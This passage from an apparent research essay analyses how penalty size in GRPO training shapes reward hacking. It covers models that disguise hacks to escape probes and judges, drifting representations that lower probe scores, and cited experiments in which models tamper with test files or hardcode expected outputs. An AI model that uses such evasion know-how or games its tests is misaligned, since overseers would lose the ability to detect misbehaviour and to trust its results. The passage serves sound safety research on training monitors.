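| 10 | No | 1 | 29 |
| 20 | Yes | 2 | 21 |
| 40 | Yes | 1 | 12 |
| 100 | No | 0 | 0 |

At a fine of 10, speeding on the less valuable trip isn't worth the risk. At 20, the detector is worth buying if the driver uses it for both trips, and the driver speeds on both because the expected fine per trip is now only 6, compared with 10 at the lower fine without a detector. With these numbers, the detector is worth buying at fines between 15 and 80, and the driver speeds on both trips at fines from 15 to 30. The driver stops speeding altogether only when the fine exceeds 80.

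Every increase in the fine leaves the driver worse off, even when the driver responds by speeding more. Stanley proves that this always holds, and that a higher fine can never encourage an offence that a person has only one chance to commit. Stanley did not conclude that fines should be low. The example suggests that a fine meant to stop the behaviour should be well above the middle range. In the three-option model, this works only if *q_d* exceeds *f*, and with the example's values it requires a penalty nearly three times the task reward.

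Nussim and Tabbach (2009) argue in *Deterrence and avoidance* that an offender facing a harsher sanction can switch to legal activities or put more effort into avoiding punishment, and that this extra avoidance can be enough to make crime rise. They find that more enforcement can increase crime in the same way. In a related paper, *Controlling Avoidance*, Tabbach and Nussim explain that avoidance and crime are generally complements, because someone who has invested in avoidance gains more from each further offence.

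Improving the legal alternative avoids this problem. Nussim and Tabbach find that subsidies for legal activities, or education and job training, reduce both crime and avoidance. The counterpart in training is a higher honest success rate, *s*. In the worked example, raising *s* from 0.35 to 0.80 cuts the penalty needed for honesty from 8.75 to 2.00 without lowering the reward for honest responses.

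Making avoidance more expensive can also work, depending on the method. Tabbach and Nussim distinguish a cost imposed in advance, such as a tax on the means of avoidance, from punishment afterwards. The advance cost reduces both avoidance and crime, but later punishment may increase both because it gives offenders one more thing to hide. A developer who adds a second penalty for responses that look disguised is punishing avoidance afterwards, and the model could again gain by finding a disguise that escapes the new penalty.

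Harsher sanctions may also make an offence more serious. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) modelled price-fixing cartels that spend more on avoiding detection when fines go up. The lower risk of detection lets the cartel overcharge its customers by more. In their model this happens only if the authorities also run a leniency programme.

### Drink-driving laws and hit-and-run crashes

Drivers who cause a crash while drunk face something close to the three options. They could have stayed sober, but now they can either wait for the police or drive away, which is risky but may remove the evidence of drinking. Tougher drink-driving laws increase the punishment they face if they wait. As the economist John Umbeck told Time, the higher the penalty, "the more there is to gain by leaving the scene".

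In March 1983 Ohio made it an offence in itself to drive with a blood alcohol level of 0.10% or more. Previously, such a reading had only created a presumption that a defendant could contest, and many drivers bargained the charge down. Theroux and Umbeck, in *Drunken Driving, Hit-and-Runs, and Bribery*, analysed more than 450,000 of the state's accident reports from January 1982 to June 1983, using the officers' judgement of whether each driver had been drinking.

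After the change, the probability that a driver in an accident had been drinking fell by about 20%, controlling for factors such as the time of day, the driver's age and local unemployment. Hit-and-runs by drinking drivers rose by 8% while those by sober drivers fell by 15%, a relative increase of about 27% for drinking drivers.

The comparison covers only the hit-and-run drivers whom the police caught, about a third of the total, and only three and a half months under the new law. Drinking drivers who fled successfully aren't counted as drinking drivers, which would exaggerate the 20% fall. Theroux and Umbeck judged that there were too few unsolved cases to account for much of the fall. If they are right, the law deterred some drinking drivers and led some others to flee. The law also raised the chance of conviction more than it raised the minimum penalties, so the comparison shows the effect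 of a higher expected punishment, not specifically a harsher one.

*Hit-and-Run or Hit-and-Stay?* (French and Gumus, 2024) covers a longer period and the whole country. Between 1982 and 2008 every American state adopted a blood alcohol limit of 0.08%, usually down from 0.10%. The researchers compared annual traffic deaths within each state before and after the change, allowing for national trends, state trends and other traffic laws. Congress had threatened to cut highway funding before 32 of the states adopted the limit, which left them little choice about the timing and makes it less likely that a rise in deaths prompted the law.

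The lower limit was associated with an 8.3% increase in hit-and-run deaths, about 2.5 more per state each year, and no detectable change in other traffic deaths. The increase was larger at weekends and in cities. French and Gumus had earlier estimated an increase of 13% to 16% for 1990 to 2010, so the size of the effect seems to depend on the period and the method.

French and Gumus suspect that drunk drivers were fleeing to avoid the tougher law, but they had no reliable record of which drivers had been drinking. They found that hit-and-run deaths also rose in the daytime, when fewer drivers are drunk, which fits this explanation poorly. The law widened the definition of the offence rather than raising a fine, and police may have enforced traffic laws more strictly at the same time.

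Drunk drivers in some states had an incentive to flee after a crash. Before 2013, leaving the scene of a fatal crash in Texas carried at most ten years in prison, half the maximum for killing someone while driving drunk. A drunk driver who fled was therefore less likely to be punished for drunk driving and faced a shorter maximum sentence if caught. French and Gumus report that Texas then made the two penalties equal. They also cite research suggesting that drunk drivers began to wear seat belts more often after the legal alcohol limit fell, apparently to give the police one less reason to stop them.

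Harsher punishment seems to deter some drink-driving. Hansen (2015), in *Punishment and Deterrence*, compared drivers whose blood alcohol was just above a legal threshold with similar drivers just below it, who face milder consequences. Being over the basic limit reduced reoffending by up to 17%, and being over the higher limit for aggravated offences reduced it by a further 9%. But reoffending figures generally count only people the police catch again, so some of the fall could come from drivers who got better at avoiding the police.

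### Where the comparison with offenders fails

These studies make it plausible that a stronger sanction can both deter misconduct and encourage concealment. They offer little guidance on how large a penalty to use in training, partly because people and training algorithms respond to penalties through different mechanisms.

A driver who hears about a new law can decide to flee the next crash without ever having fled before. Becker noted that the economic theory doesn't require "lightning-fast calculation", but it does require people to respond to punishments they expect. Training doesn't require the model to expect a penalty or deliberate over its size, because the algorithm reinforces whichever sampled responses received more reward. A disguise that would receive a very high reward therefore has no effect on training until the model happens to produce it.

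The thresholds in the three-option model therefore identify the option with the highest reward, which training may not reach. If no disguised response ever appeared during a run with a penalty of 3, the run could end in honest work even though disguise would have brought a higher reward.

A person can also avoid the situation, for example by leaving the car at home. The model has to respond to every prompt, so it can only opt out by writing something useless.

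Another difference is that Stanley's driver has to buy the radar detector up front, which isn't worth the price when fines are low. In training, nothing is deducted from the reward for the many responses the model produced before it found a disguise. Once updates have made the disguise common, the model can use it on other problems where the same trick works, and it loses only some task reward each time, possibly close to none. If it loses none and the monitor flags the disguised form less often, disguise earns more reward than open misbehaviour under any penalty, however small.

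## How does the training algorithm respond to a larger penalty?

GRPO rescales rewards within each group of responses to the same problem, so a tenfold increase in the penalty can leave training almost unchanged. It also learns only from responses the model has written, so the model may never learn a disguise even if it offers the highest expected reward.

### When the size of the penalty cancels out

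On a problem from the coding environment that is too hard for the model, a group of 16 responses might contain 12 honest failures, which earn 0.5 each, and 4 hacks that the monitor flags, which earn 3.5 − *P* each. When a group contains only two different rewards, the size of the gap between them doesn't affect the advantages, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which grows in proportion to the gap.

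On this problem, the training algorithm responds only to whether the penalty is below, at, or above 3. At a penalty of 2.99, a flagged hack earns 0.51, which is 0.01 more than a failure, so the hack gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. At 3.01 the signs flip, so the hack gets −1.73 and each failure +0.58. A penalty of 30 produces the same advantages as 3.01. At exactly 3, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group.

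The cancellation is complete when every response in a group earns the same task reward. The total rewards then differ only because of the monitor, so *P* drops out of the advantages for both fixed and proportional penalties. Suppose the model hacks a problem in all 16 responses and the monitor misses one. The missed hack has an advantage of +3.87 and each flagged one has −0.26, whether the penalty is 0.3 or 30. Once hacking dominates a group, even a tiny penalty trains the model to evade the monitor as strongly as a large one would. If the monitor catches all 16, a fixed penalty of any size has no effect because it lowers every reward equally.

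If all 16 responses in a group are honest failures and the monitor wrongly flags one, the flagged response gets an advantage of −3.87, regardless of the penalty's size. The model fails most of its attempts early in training, so groups like this are probably common.

### A group with correct answers, mistakes and hacks

The size of the penalty matters when a group contains at least three different rewards. Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct and earn 3.5, 8 are wrong and earn 0.5, and 4 are flagged hacks that earn 3.5 − *P*. The table gives the advantage of each kind of response.

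| Penalty | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Flagged hack | Gap between correct and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.51 | −0.90 | 0.30 | 2.41 |
| 3 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 2.31 |
| 6 | 1.41 | 0.00 | −1.41 | 1.41 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.33 | −1.67 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.49 | −1.72 | 0.25 |

At a penalty of 1.5, half the task reward, training still reinforces flagged hacks. Doubling the penalty from 3 to 6 makes training discourage them nearly two and a half times as strongly. Raising it from 6 to 30 strengthens this effect by only about a fifth, and in this group a flagged hack's advantage can't fall below −1.73, however large the penalty.

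A larger penalty deters hacking more, but it also weakens the training signal for the task. Raising the penalty from 3 to 30 shrinks the normalized gap between correct and wrong answers from 2.31 to 0.25. Their rewards still differ by 3.0, but that difference is divided by the standard deviation, which the very low rewards for flagged hacks have increased.

Above a penalty of 6, wrong answers have a positive advantage, so training reinforces them. The flagged hacks pull the group's average below 0.5, so an ordinary failure scores above average. In general, this happens when *P*/*R* exceeds 1 plus the number of correct answers divided by the number of flagged hacks. With equal numbers of the two, the threshold is twice the task reward, which is the largest penalty that Wong and colleagues tried. With one correct answer and four flagged hacks, it is 1.25 times the task reward, and with no correct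 answers, any penalty above the task reward reinforces failure. As the penalty grows, training therefore reinforces failure on the hardest problems first, which is one way a model can learn to produce useless answers.

Suppose the monitor misses one of the four hacks. The missed hack earns 3.5 and has the same advantage as a correct answer. Its advantage exceeds that of a flagged hack by 2.2 at a penalty of 3, 2.9 at penalties of 6 and 12, and 2.7 at 30. The benefit of avoiding a flag therefore levels off and then shrinks slightly inside a GRPO group, whereas in the three-option model it grows in proportion to the penalty.

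The missed hack's lead over a wrong answer falls much further, from 2.2 at a penalty of 3 to 0.27 at a penalty of 30. A very large penalty therefore weakens the reinforcement of both missed hacks and honest successes. This effect lasts only while the group contains flagged hacks. Once they are gone, the remaining rewards are 3.5 and 0.5, and a missed hack regains its full lead over a wrong answer.

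Some variants of GRPO, such as Dr. GRPO, subtract the average reward but don't divide by the standard deviation. The gap in advantage between correct and wrong answers then stays at 3.0 under every penalty, while a flagged hack's advantage falls from −0.75 at a penalty of 3 to −21 at a penalty of 30. Later stages of the update can reintroduce some of the rescaling. Wong and colleagues, who do use the division, also cap the overall size of each gradient, and their optimiser, AdamW, scales its steps by the size of recent gradients. With settings like these, a very large penalty could weaken the learning signal from task reward even without the division.

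### How a behaviour spreads

An advantage affects training only if the model writes a response that receives it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how behaviours spread with an equation from evolutionary biology. George Price published it in 1970 to explain how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E[*ω*Δ*s*]

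Here *s* is a response's score for some trait, for example 1 for a disguised hack and 0 for anything else. *T* is the average score over everything the model might write, and *ω* is a response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The first term, selection, is the covariance between *s* and *ω*, so the trait becomes more common if the responses that have it gain probability. The second term, transmission, covers any change in the score of the same response.

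Suppose 1% of responses are disguised hacks and an update makes them 1.5 times as likely. The covariance is 0.01 × 1.5 − 0.01, or 0.005, so their share rises to 1.5%. If no possible response is a disguised hack, the covariance is zero, however much reward a disguise would earn.

Soubki and colleagues illustrate this with a toy policy that chooses among 16 answers to each of 512 prompts. Each answer has a hidden quality that sets its chance of a reward, and some answers carry a trait that does not directly affect the reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when the better answers tended to carry it and less common when the worse ones did. A trait that no answer carried could not spread. The equation fits the toy policy exactly because it is an identity. It accounts for a change after the update, but predicting the next change requires further assumptions.

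In the more informative experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on four-option arithmetic questions and included a user's guess in each prompt. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the guesses in training were right at least half the time, the models followed almost every wrong guess in the evaluation. When the guesses were right 10% or 25% of the time, changing the guess had almost no effect on the answers. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so the models learned to follow the guess only when doing so earned reward more often than picking at random.

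A disguise could spread in the same way, even if the reward has no term for it, because any feature of hacks that correlates with fewer flags also correlates with more reward. Soubki and colleagues suggest using the proportional penalty to discourage an undesirable trait, subtracting a multiple of the trait's score from the reward, but they didn't train a model that way. A real monitor can give a low score to a response that has the trait, and the penalty would then be small.

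The transmission term matters for probes because they read activations, which change as the model trains. Wong and colleagues measure this effect as representation drift, the change in a probe's score on the same text when the trained model's activations replace the original model's. A model under a probe penalty can therefore lower its average score by writing different responses or by representing the same responses differently. A judge reads only the text, so it should give the same response the same score regardless of which version of the model wrote it.

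Soubki and colleagues ruled out the second possibility in an experiment on 15 internal features of a two-billion-parameter model. They froze all the layers up to the one they measured, so only selection could change the averages. Their estimates correlated with the measured changes at 0.98. They note that freezing those layers may be impractical in realistic training.

### Forecasting which behaviours will grow

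Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar idea to make forecasts before training. The company found that a behaviour's frequency at the start was a useful guide to its frequency at the end, but that reinforcement learning could change it dramatically. The forecast improved when it also took into account how much reward the behaviour earned. In the company's formula, the weight that a behaviour gains from each batch is:

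gain = constant × share of responses × average advantage

Reflection AI fitted the constant on one completed run and measured everything else at step 0, from a few dozen groups of responses. A version of the formula for reward predicted the gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simpler estimate based on the best of several attempts. The version for behaviours predicted whether training would amplify or suppress a misbehaviour under different reward functions. The company used these predictions to reduce habits such as heavy use of templates and unnecessary formatting. These habits are mild and easy to see, so the results only indirectly support forecasts about disguised hacks.

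For the group of 16, a very large penalty looks worse under this formula than it does from the advantages alone. At a penalty of 6, correct answers gain 0.25 × 1.41 = 0.35 and wrong answers gain nothing. At a penalty of 30, correct answers gain 0.18, while wrong answers gain 0.25 because there are twice as many of them. The update would then make wrong answers more likely relative to correct ones. In this group, the reversal begins at a penalty of 18, six times the task reward. The calculation treats all wrong answers as one behaviour, but real failures vary and may not reinforce each other much.

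Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantitatively describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Discussion of how traits change relies mostly on qualitative arguments, such as the case for starting a penalty early. The researchers hope that measurements will make such arguments easier to compare and test.

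### Can an early penalty stop disguise before it starts?

Suppose the model almost never hacks at first, and disguised hacks are even rarer. If the monitor catches the first few open hacks, the penalty may keep the model from hacking often enough to produce a disguised one that the monitor misses.

In Reflection AI's formula, a behaviour's gain is proportional to its share of responses, so a rare behaviour grows very slowly at first. As a rough estimate, a behaviour that has the same advantage but starts out ten times rarer needs about ten times as many updates to become common. If open hacking would take over in 100 updates without a monitor, a disguised hack that starts at a tenth of the frequency would need about 1,000. A run of 400 steps, the length Wong and colleagues used for coding, would probably end before then.

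If the penalty is too small, open hacking can still spread, and the hacks that escape the monitor become more common with it. If one hack in ten escapes and open hacking grows from 0.1% of responses to 50%, the number of escaping hacks also grows 500-fold. The early-penalty argument therefore supports a penalty large enough to make open hacking unprofitable from the first step. It gives little reason to use a much larger one, because raising the penalty further soon adds little pressure against flagged hacks.

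Rare behaviours grow slowly, but a penalty also removes them slowly because there are few examples to penalise. An early penalty may hold hacking at a low rate without eliminating it, so the model still produces an occasional hack that the monitor could miss. In the coding environment, a run has 102,400 responses (400 steps of 256). If the model kept attempting hacks at its starting rate of 0.09%, a run would contain about 92 attempts. A judge that misses a third of hacks would let through about 30 of them, and a monitor that misses 1% would let through about one.

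An unflagged hack that succeeds in a group of otherwise honest failures gets an advantage of +3.87 however large the penalty is, because the monitor doesn't penalize it. The case for an early penalty is therefore much stronger when the monitor catches almost every hack at the start.

Updates also affect responses that the model didn't write. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, calculate how far reinforcing one response would raise or lower the probability of another. On maths problems, reinforcing a correct solution strengthened another correct solution much more when both used the same method. If open and disguised hacks are linked in the same way, penalising open hacks would also suppress disguised ones, even if the model had never written any. Reinforcing a disguised hack that escaped the monitor could likewise revive open hacking. Huang and colleagues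 did not study hacks, and the strength of this link probably differs between disguises.

Two other conditions make an early penalty more likely to work. If the intended task is easy, honest successes may become common before the model discovers the flaw. If the hack is hard enough that the model has to work it out in written reasoning, a monitor that reads the reasoning is more likely to catch it. Wong and colleagues turned reasoning off, so they couldn't test the second condition.

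### When disguised variants are already common

An early penalty can't prevent a model from discovering something it already does. Wong and colleagues' usual judge missed about a third of hacks from the outset, and their standard probe missed about half. Many of the first hacks in a run would therefore escape detection, and the penalty would shift the balance towards undetected hacks from the beginning. The post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, calls one way a model's starting point can shape training "rich-get-richer dynamics". A form of hacking that is already common and seldom flagged would have this kind of head start.

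The coding experiments partly test this. Wong and colleagues applied their penalties from the start of training, before hacking had emerged, and most runs with the standard judge or probe still ended in hacking. In the probe runs, the model first came to favour hacks that the probe would have missed even on the original model's activations. The model's representations drifted only after hacking had become dominant. This order fits the case in which variants that escape detection are present from the start.

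This result is weaker evidence against early penalties in general. At the usual relative penalty of 1, even open hacking initially earned more reward than honest work. A fair test would need a penalty large enough to make open hacking earn less than honest work, and a monitor that catches nearly every early hack.

Wong and colleagues also looked for features of the text that were associated with the judge's misses. All the associations were weak, so changes in how often the features appeared are poor evidence for any single account. One feature appeared in about 5% of hacks in runs without a monitor and 29% in runs with the judge, while another was absent without a monitor and reached only 2% with the judge. These two changes look like selection acting faster on features that are already common. But the feature most strongly associated with misses fell from 90% to 64%, and one associated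 with detection rose from 20% to 37%.

A probe trained on hacks from the coding environment itself suppressed hacking in seven runs with new random seeds, yet the average representation drift in those runs was −0.32, on a score that runs from 0 to 1. In three more runs, which reused the seeds that had supplied the probe's training examples, hacking never took over and there was no drift. An early penalty can therefore stop hacking from spreading while the model still learns to lower the probe's score. One possible reason is group normalisation. When all the responses to a problem earn the same task reward, the monitor's errors on honest work are the only source of advantage, so they push the model to lower the score even if it never hacks.

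Varied training tasks could also help a rare disguise become common. In the toy mathematical model described in the post *Physics of RL*, reasoning that aims directly at the reward can dominate after training even when it is very rare at first, provided that the training is diverse enough. A disguise that worked under the same monitor in many environments might benefit in the same way, because each environment would reinforce it. The post presents its result as a hypothesis about reward-seeking, and applying it to disguise is speculative.

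Good practical evidence supports the claim that a model can't learn from behaviour it never produces. Reflection AI wanted Beam to decline factual questions when it didn't know the answer, but it rarely did at first. The company added examples of declining before reinforcement learning began, then chose questions that the model sometimes declined and sometimes answered. The claim that an early penalty prevents disguise is much less certain. Wong and colleagues varied the size, form and sensitivity of their penalties, but not when the penalties began. A direct test would start the same penalty at step 0 in some runs and after hacking had spread in others, ideally with a known share of disguised hacks in the starting model.

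### What the KL term adds

Because the KL term charges for drift from the starting model, a disguise that the starting model would almost never write costs more than one it often writes. If the starting model produces a disguise with probability *p*, a model that always uses it incurs a cost of roughly:

KL weight × ln(1/*p*)

For a disguise with a probability of one in a million, the logarithm is 13.8. The resulting KL penalty is 0.014 at the weight of 0.001 that Wong and colleagues used, and 0.55 at the 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*. GRPO weighs this against advantages it has already divided by the standard deviation. In the group of 16 with one missed hack, avoiding a flag raised the advantage by at least 2.2 at monitor penalties of 3 and above, far more than the KL penalty at either weight.

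The KL term has more influence when the penalty is very large. At a penalty of 30, the missed hack's lead over a wrong answer was only 0.27, less than the 0.55 that the KL term subtracts. A correct answer has the same small lead, but the KL term subtracts far less from it if the starting model already solves the problem fairly often. A strong KL term combined with a very large penalty could hold back an unfamiliar disguise more than familiar honest work, as long as flagged hacks keep raising the group's standard deviation.

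Huang and colleagues prove a general limit on this protection. They group responses into strategies, so that updates strengthen or weaken all the responses in a strategy together, and assume that each strategy has a fixed reward. If the best strategy's reward exceeds the second best's by enough relative to the KL weight, the optimum puts nearly all the probability on the best strategy. For a disguise that starts with a probability of one in a million, the formula for that optimum implies that a lead of about 18 times the KL weight is enough to raise its probability to 99%. The required lead is 0.018 at a KL weight of 0.001 and 0.74 at a weight of 0.04.

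The KL term also can't be relied on to prevent representation drift, because it compares only the probabilities of output tokens. If training changes the activations that a probe reads without changing those probabilities, the KL term doesn't penalize the change.

Wong and colleagues kept the KL weight at 0.001 in all their runs, so their results don't show how a stronger KL term would interact with a monitor. A stronger term would probably slow honest learning too, because a model has to move away from its starting point to learn to solve new problems.

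## Do larger penalties work when the detector cannot be fooled?

If a detector makes no mistakes, or makes them at random, a model cannot disguise its misbehaviour. Training against such a detector separates the effect of penalty size from the effect of disguise. Researchers can do this only on tasks where they have their own reliable way to check every response.

### An exact detector for a number puzzle

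One group of researchers turned the number game Countdown into a small coding task. The model is given a few numbers and a target, such as 6, 10, 83 and 96 with a target of 57, and must write an expression that uses each number once and equals the target. It receives an answer file and a file with the test that checks the answer, and returns edited versions of both. The task reward is 1 if the returned test accepts the returned answer, so the model can earn it by solving the puzzle or by editing the files so that a wrong answer passes.

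The researchers kept the original puzzle, so they could check the arithmetic themselves. A response counts as a hack if it passes its own test without solving the original puzzle. The response's wording and layout don't affect this check. The detection rate stays at 1 and the false-positive rate at 0 throughout training.

Checking the outcome also catches kinds of tampering that a narrower detector would miss. A 7-billion-parameter model changed the test file in nearly all its hacks, but a 3-billion-parameter model never changed that file and altered the puzzle instead. A detector that only compared the returned test with the original would have missed every hack by the smaller model.

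The penalty experiments used the larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It had already learned to hack from supervised training on worked examples, a few of which contained hacks. Hacks in 1% of the examples were enough to teach the behavior. In the reinforcement learning that followed, a correct solution earned a reward of 1, a failed attempt earned 0, and a hack earned 1 minus a flat penalty of 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75.

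Without a penalty, the model ended up hacking almost every time. All three penalties kept the hacking rate below 20%, and the larger ones reduced it more. The share of puzzles the model really solved recovered and kept improving as training went on. Prompt instructions not to tamper with the test reduced hacking faster than the penalties did, but the stricter version reduced correct solutions to zero.

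### Why penalties below the task reward worked

All three penalties were smaller than the task reward, so a hack still earned more than an honest failure. For an exact detector, the two-option threshold for the relative penalty is 1 − *s*, the share of honest attempts that fail. The table gives the success rate on a puzzle above which honest work earns more than hacking.

| Penalty | Reward for a hack | Success rate needed |
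|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | Above 75% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | Above 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | Above 25% |

GRPO, which compared eight responses to each puzzle in these runs, applies the same threshold within each group. A hack gets a negative advantage exactly when the penalty exceeds the share of the group's honest attempts that failed. Suppose a group contains two correct answers, three honest failures and three hacks. Three of the five honest attempts failed, so the threshold is 0.6. A hack's advantage is +0.52 at a penalty of 0.25, +0.16 at 0.50 and −0.24 at 0.75.

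This probably explains how even the smallest penalty could break an established habit of hacking. A model that hacks whenever it can't find the answer produces few honest failures, so its groups consist mainly of hacks and correct answers. In a group with one correct answer and seven hacks, the correct answer has an advantage of +2.65 and each hack has −0.38, whatever the size of the penalty. Any penalty therefore pushes the model towards solving more often the puzzles it sometimes solves. On puzzles it never solves, all eight responses may be hacks with the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the group. Some hacking should persist on those puzzles until the penalty exceeds the task reward.

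The low hacking rates don't prove that the model gave up tampering. The penalty applies only when the answer is wrong, so a model could, as in the coding environment, attempt every puzzle and also tamper every time in case its answer is wrong. If it solved 85% of the puzzles, its measured hacking rate would be 15%. This strategy earns more than honest work at any penalty below 1. Ruling it out would require counting every altered file, including those that came with a correct answer.

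In *Steering RL Training*, Wong and colleagues trained models in a coding environment with exact labels and a relative penalty of 1. All three runs ended with almost no hacking, and the resulting models solved more problems than models trained in an environment without the flaw. Wong and colleagues did not expect this gain and had no firm explanation for it. One possible explanation they give is that something like hacking may also happen, unnoticed, in the environment without the flaw.

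### Detectors that make random mistakes

Real monitors make mistakes, so Wong and colleagues also trained models against simulated monitors that randomly flip some of the exact labels. The monitors were 90%, 70% and 50% accurate, and the penalty equaled the task reward for all three.

A model can't exploit these mistakes because they don't depend on what it wrote. Two identical hacks may get different labels. If one escapes the penalty, the update makes similar hacks more likely, but those hacks are no more likely to escape in the next batch. In the three-option model, *q_d* always equals *q*, so only open misbehaviour and honest work are left to compare.

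Wong and colleagues trained ten models per monitor, each with a different random seed. They counted a run as hacked if hacks came to outnumber correct answers, or if the share of correct answers fell below about 6%. The more accurate simulated monitors produced fewer hacked runs and models that programmed better. The simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy did at least as well on both measures as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

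The table compares them with the standard probe and the usual judge. The last column gives the two-option threshold, as a relative penalty, for a model that solves 20% of the problems.

| Monitor | Accuracy | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 90% | 90% | 10% | 1.00 |
| Judge | 86% | 67% | 3.5% | 1.25 |
| Probe | 76% | 51% | 9.6% | 1.93 |
| Simulated | 70% | 70% | 30% | 2.00 |

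The most informative comparison is between the judge and the simulated monitor with 70% accuracy. Before training, they caught about the same share of hacks, but the simulated monitor wrongly flagged more than eight times as many other responses. By the arithmetic, it should have needed a much larger penalty than the judge, but it suppressed hacking at least as well with the same one. Wong and colleagues conclude that a monitor's robustness and the lack of a pattern in its errors predict its success in training better than its initial accuracy does.

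Random false flags may also have helped by slowing down all learning. Suppose the model can't solve a problem, and its group of 16 responses contains 15 honest failures and one hack that the monitor misses. If the monitor flags none of the honest failures, the hack has an advantage of +3.87. A monitor with 70% accuracy would typically flag about five of them. The penalties widen the spread of rewards, and the hack's advantage falls to about +2.2. The model therefore learns the hack more slowly, as it would a rare correct answer. Some runs with this monitor may have avoided hacking partly because the model hadn't had time to learn it.

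Chance also matters a lot. With ten runs for each monitor, a single run changes the share of hacked runs by ten percentage points. In *Steering RL Training*, most runs either avoided hacking almost completely or ended with a hacking rate of 40% to 60%, so the average of 15% under the simulated monitor with 90% accuracy mostly reflects the one run that failed, not how often a typical model hacked.

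Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty only with their probe, so the benefit of a larger penalty for a monitor with random errors is a prediction from arithmetic. Hacking should become unprofitable, even on problems that the model never solves, when the relative penalty exceeds 1.25 at 90% accuracy or 2.5 at 70% accuracy.

### Equal accuracy can call for different penalties

Suppose two monitors each catch 67% of hacks and wrongly flag 3.5% of honest responses. One misses a random third of hacks, and the other always misses the same kinds. At the start of training, both need a relative penalty of about 1.25 if the model solves 20% of problems.

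With the first monitor, that figure stays the same or falls as the model improves at the task. With the second, training reinforces hacks that escape detection, so the kinds the monitor misses become more common and its detection rate falls. The relative penalty needed is about 3.0 at a detection rate of 30% and about 12 at 10%. Both monitors get the same scores on a test set gathered before training, so a developer can't use those scores to predict which situation will occur.

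Two of the real judges that Wong and colleagues tested come close to this example. Before training, Qwen3 235B and a larger model, GLM 5.1, both caught 67% of hacks, with false-positive rates of 3.5% and 4.2%. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as the monitor hacked less than those trained with Qwen3 235B and solved more of the test problems (19.4% compared with 12.7%). GLM 5.1 also lost less of its accuracy during training. Wong and colleagues tested only four judges and say more should be tested before anyone relies on this result.

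Errors with a pattern can also help the developer. *Steering RL Training* describes a probe fitted to hacks from the coding environment. The probe was about 80% accurate during training, yet none of its three penalty runs ended in hacking, and none contained more than three hacks in total. One of the three runs with the simulated 90%-accurate monitor did end in hacking. The paper suggests that the probe may have picked up precursors of hacking. If some of its false flags fell on correct programs that also replaced the test function, they would have discouraged replacing it, the habit that leads to hacks. Random false flags can't do that. But the difference between no failed runs and one in three could easily be luck.

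### Exact detectors cover few kinds of misbehaviour

A detector that checks whether the answer is right can usually replace the flawed grader. In the Countdown task, a penalty of 1 would reduce the reward for a hack to 0. The total reward would then be 1 for a correct solution and 0 for everything else, as it would be with an accurate grader. A developer who can run this check on every response has little need for a separate penalty, except to make hacking score lower than failing.

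A penalty is more useful when the developer can easily detect a particular kind of tampering but can't check the answer itself. The paper that introduced the Countdown task notes that tampering with tests is the most common loophole for software agents and is easy to detect as it happens. It therefore describes penalties as practical for such agents if the developer knows about the loophole in advance. It recommends penalties over prompt changes because, in its runs, only penalties preserved the model's ability to solve the puzzles honestly.

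Many shortcuts don't change the tests. After training their models on Countdown, the researchers gave them ordinary programming problems. One model returned 1 for every input because both visible tests expected it. Another recognised the inputs in the visible tests and returned the matching answers. Comparing test files would not reveal either shortcut. A developer could instead flag every program that passes the visible tests and fails hidden ones, but that would also penalise honest mistakes. After reading the code, the researchers judged that two programs that passed the visible tests had ordinary bugs. One missed a boundary case, and the other handled overlapping intervals wrongly.

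Hacking can also spread from tasks with an exact detector to tasks without one. Qwen3-8B learned to hack while training on Countdown without a penalty, and then attempted LeetCode problems. Among its programs that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones, the share that cheated rose from almost zero in the original model to 17% after supervised training and 45% after reinforcement learning.

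Outside mathematics and code, even the reference labels are approximate. In the medical chat environment of Wong and colleagues, a language model decides whether an answer agrees with the physician's. People who checked 50 of its decisions agreed with 96% of them. In a third environment, the model writes short biographies, and the flawed reward gives too much weight to detail. Language models extract the factual claims and compare them with Wikipedia, and human checkers agreed with 88.5% of their verdicts. Wong and colleagues chose to count a biography as a hack, rather than just a poor one, if it contains at least 11 checkable claims and Wikipedia supports fewer than a fifth of them. A monitor built on labels like these would also make errors, and those errors are unlikely to be random.

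## What happens when the penalty grows and the detector can be fooled?

With a real monitor, penalty size can affect both how often the model misbehaves and how well the monitor keeps catching it. Wong and colleagues tested penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 times the task reward in their coding environment. They used their standard coding probe, which caught 51% of hacks before training and wrongly flagged 9.6% of other responses. At each size, they tried a fixed penalty and one proportional to the probe's score, training ten models for each combination. They did not vary penalty size for judges.

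### How much of the reward comes from the monitor

The same experiments also changed the monitor's threshold, and some runs dropped flagged responses instead of penalising them. To compare such different set-ups, Wong and colleagues defined a quantity called monitor reward dominance:

dominance = average of |penalty| / (|format reward| + |correctness reward|), over the first 20 steps

The format reward is 0.5 for code that compiles, and the correctness reward is 3.0 for passing the tests. The first 20 steps were chosen because hacking had not yet begun.

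Suppose every response compiles and 20% are correct, so the average reward before the penalty is 1.1. If the probe flags 9.6% of responses and each flag subtracts 3.0 from the reward, the average penalty is 0.29 and the dominance is about 0.26. The table repeats this estimate for other fixed penalties, using the error rates that Wong and colleagues measured before training.

| Monitor | Relative penalty | Estimated dominance |
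|---|---|---|
| Probe, strict threshold | 1 | 0.02 |
| Usual judge | 1 | 0.10 |
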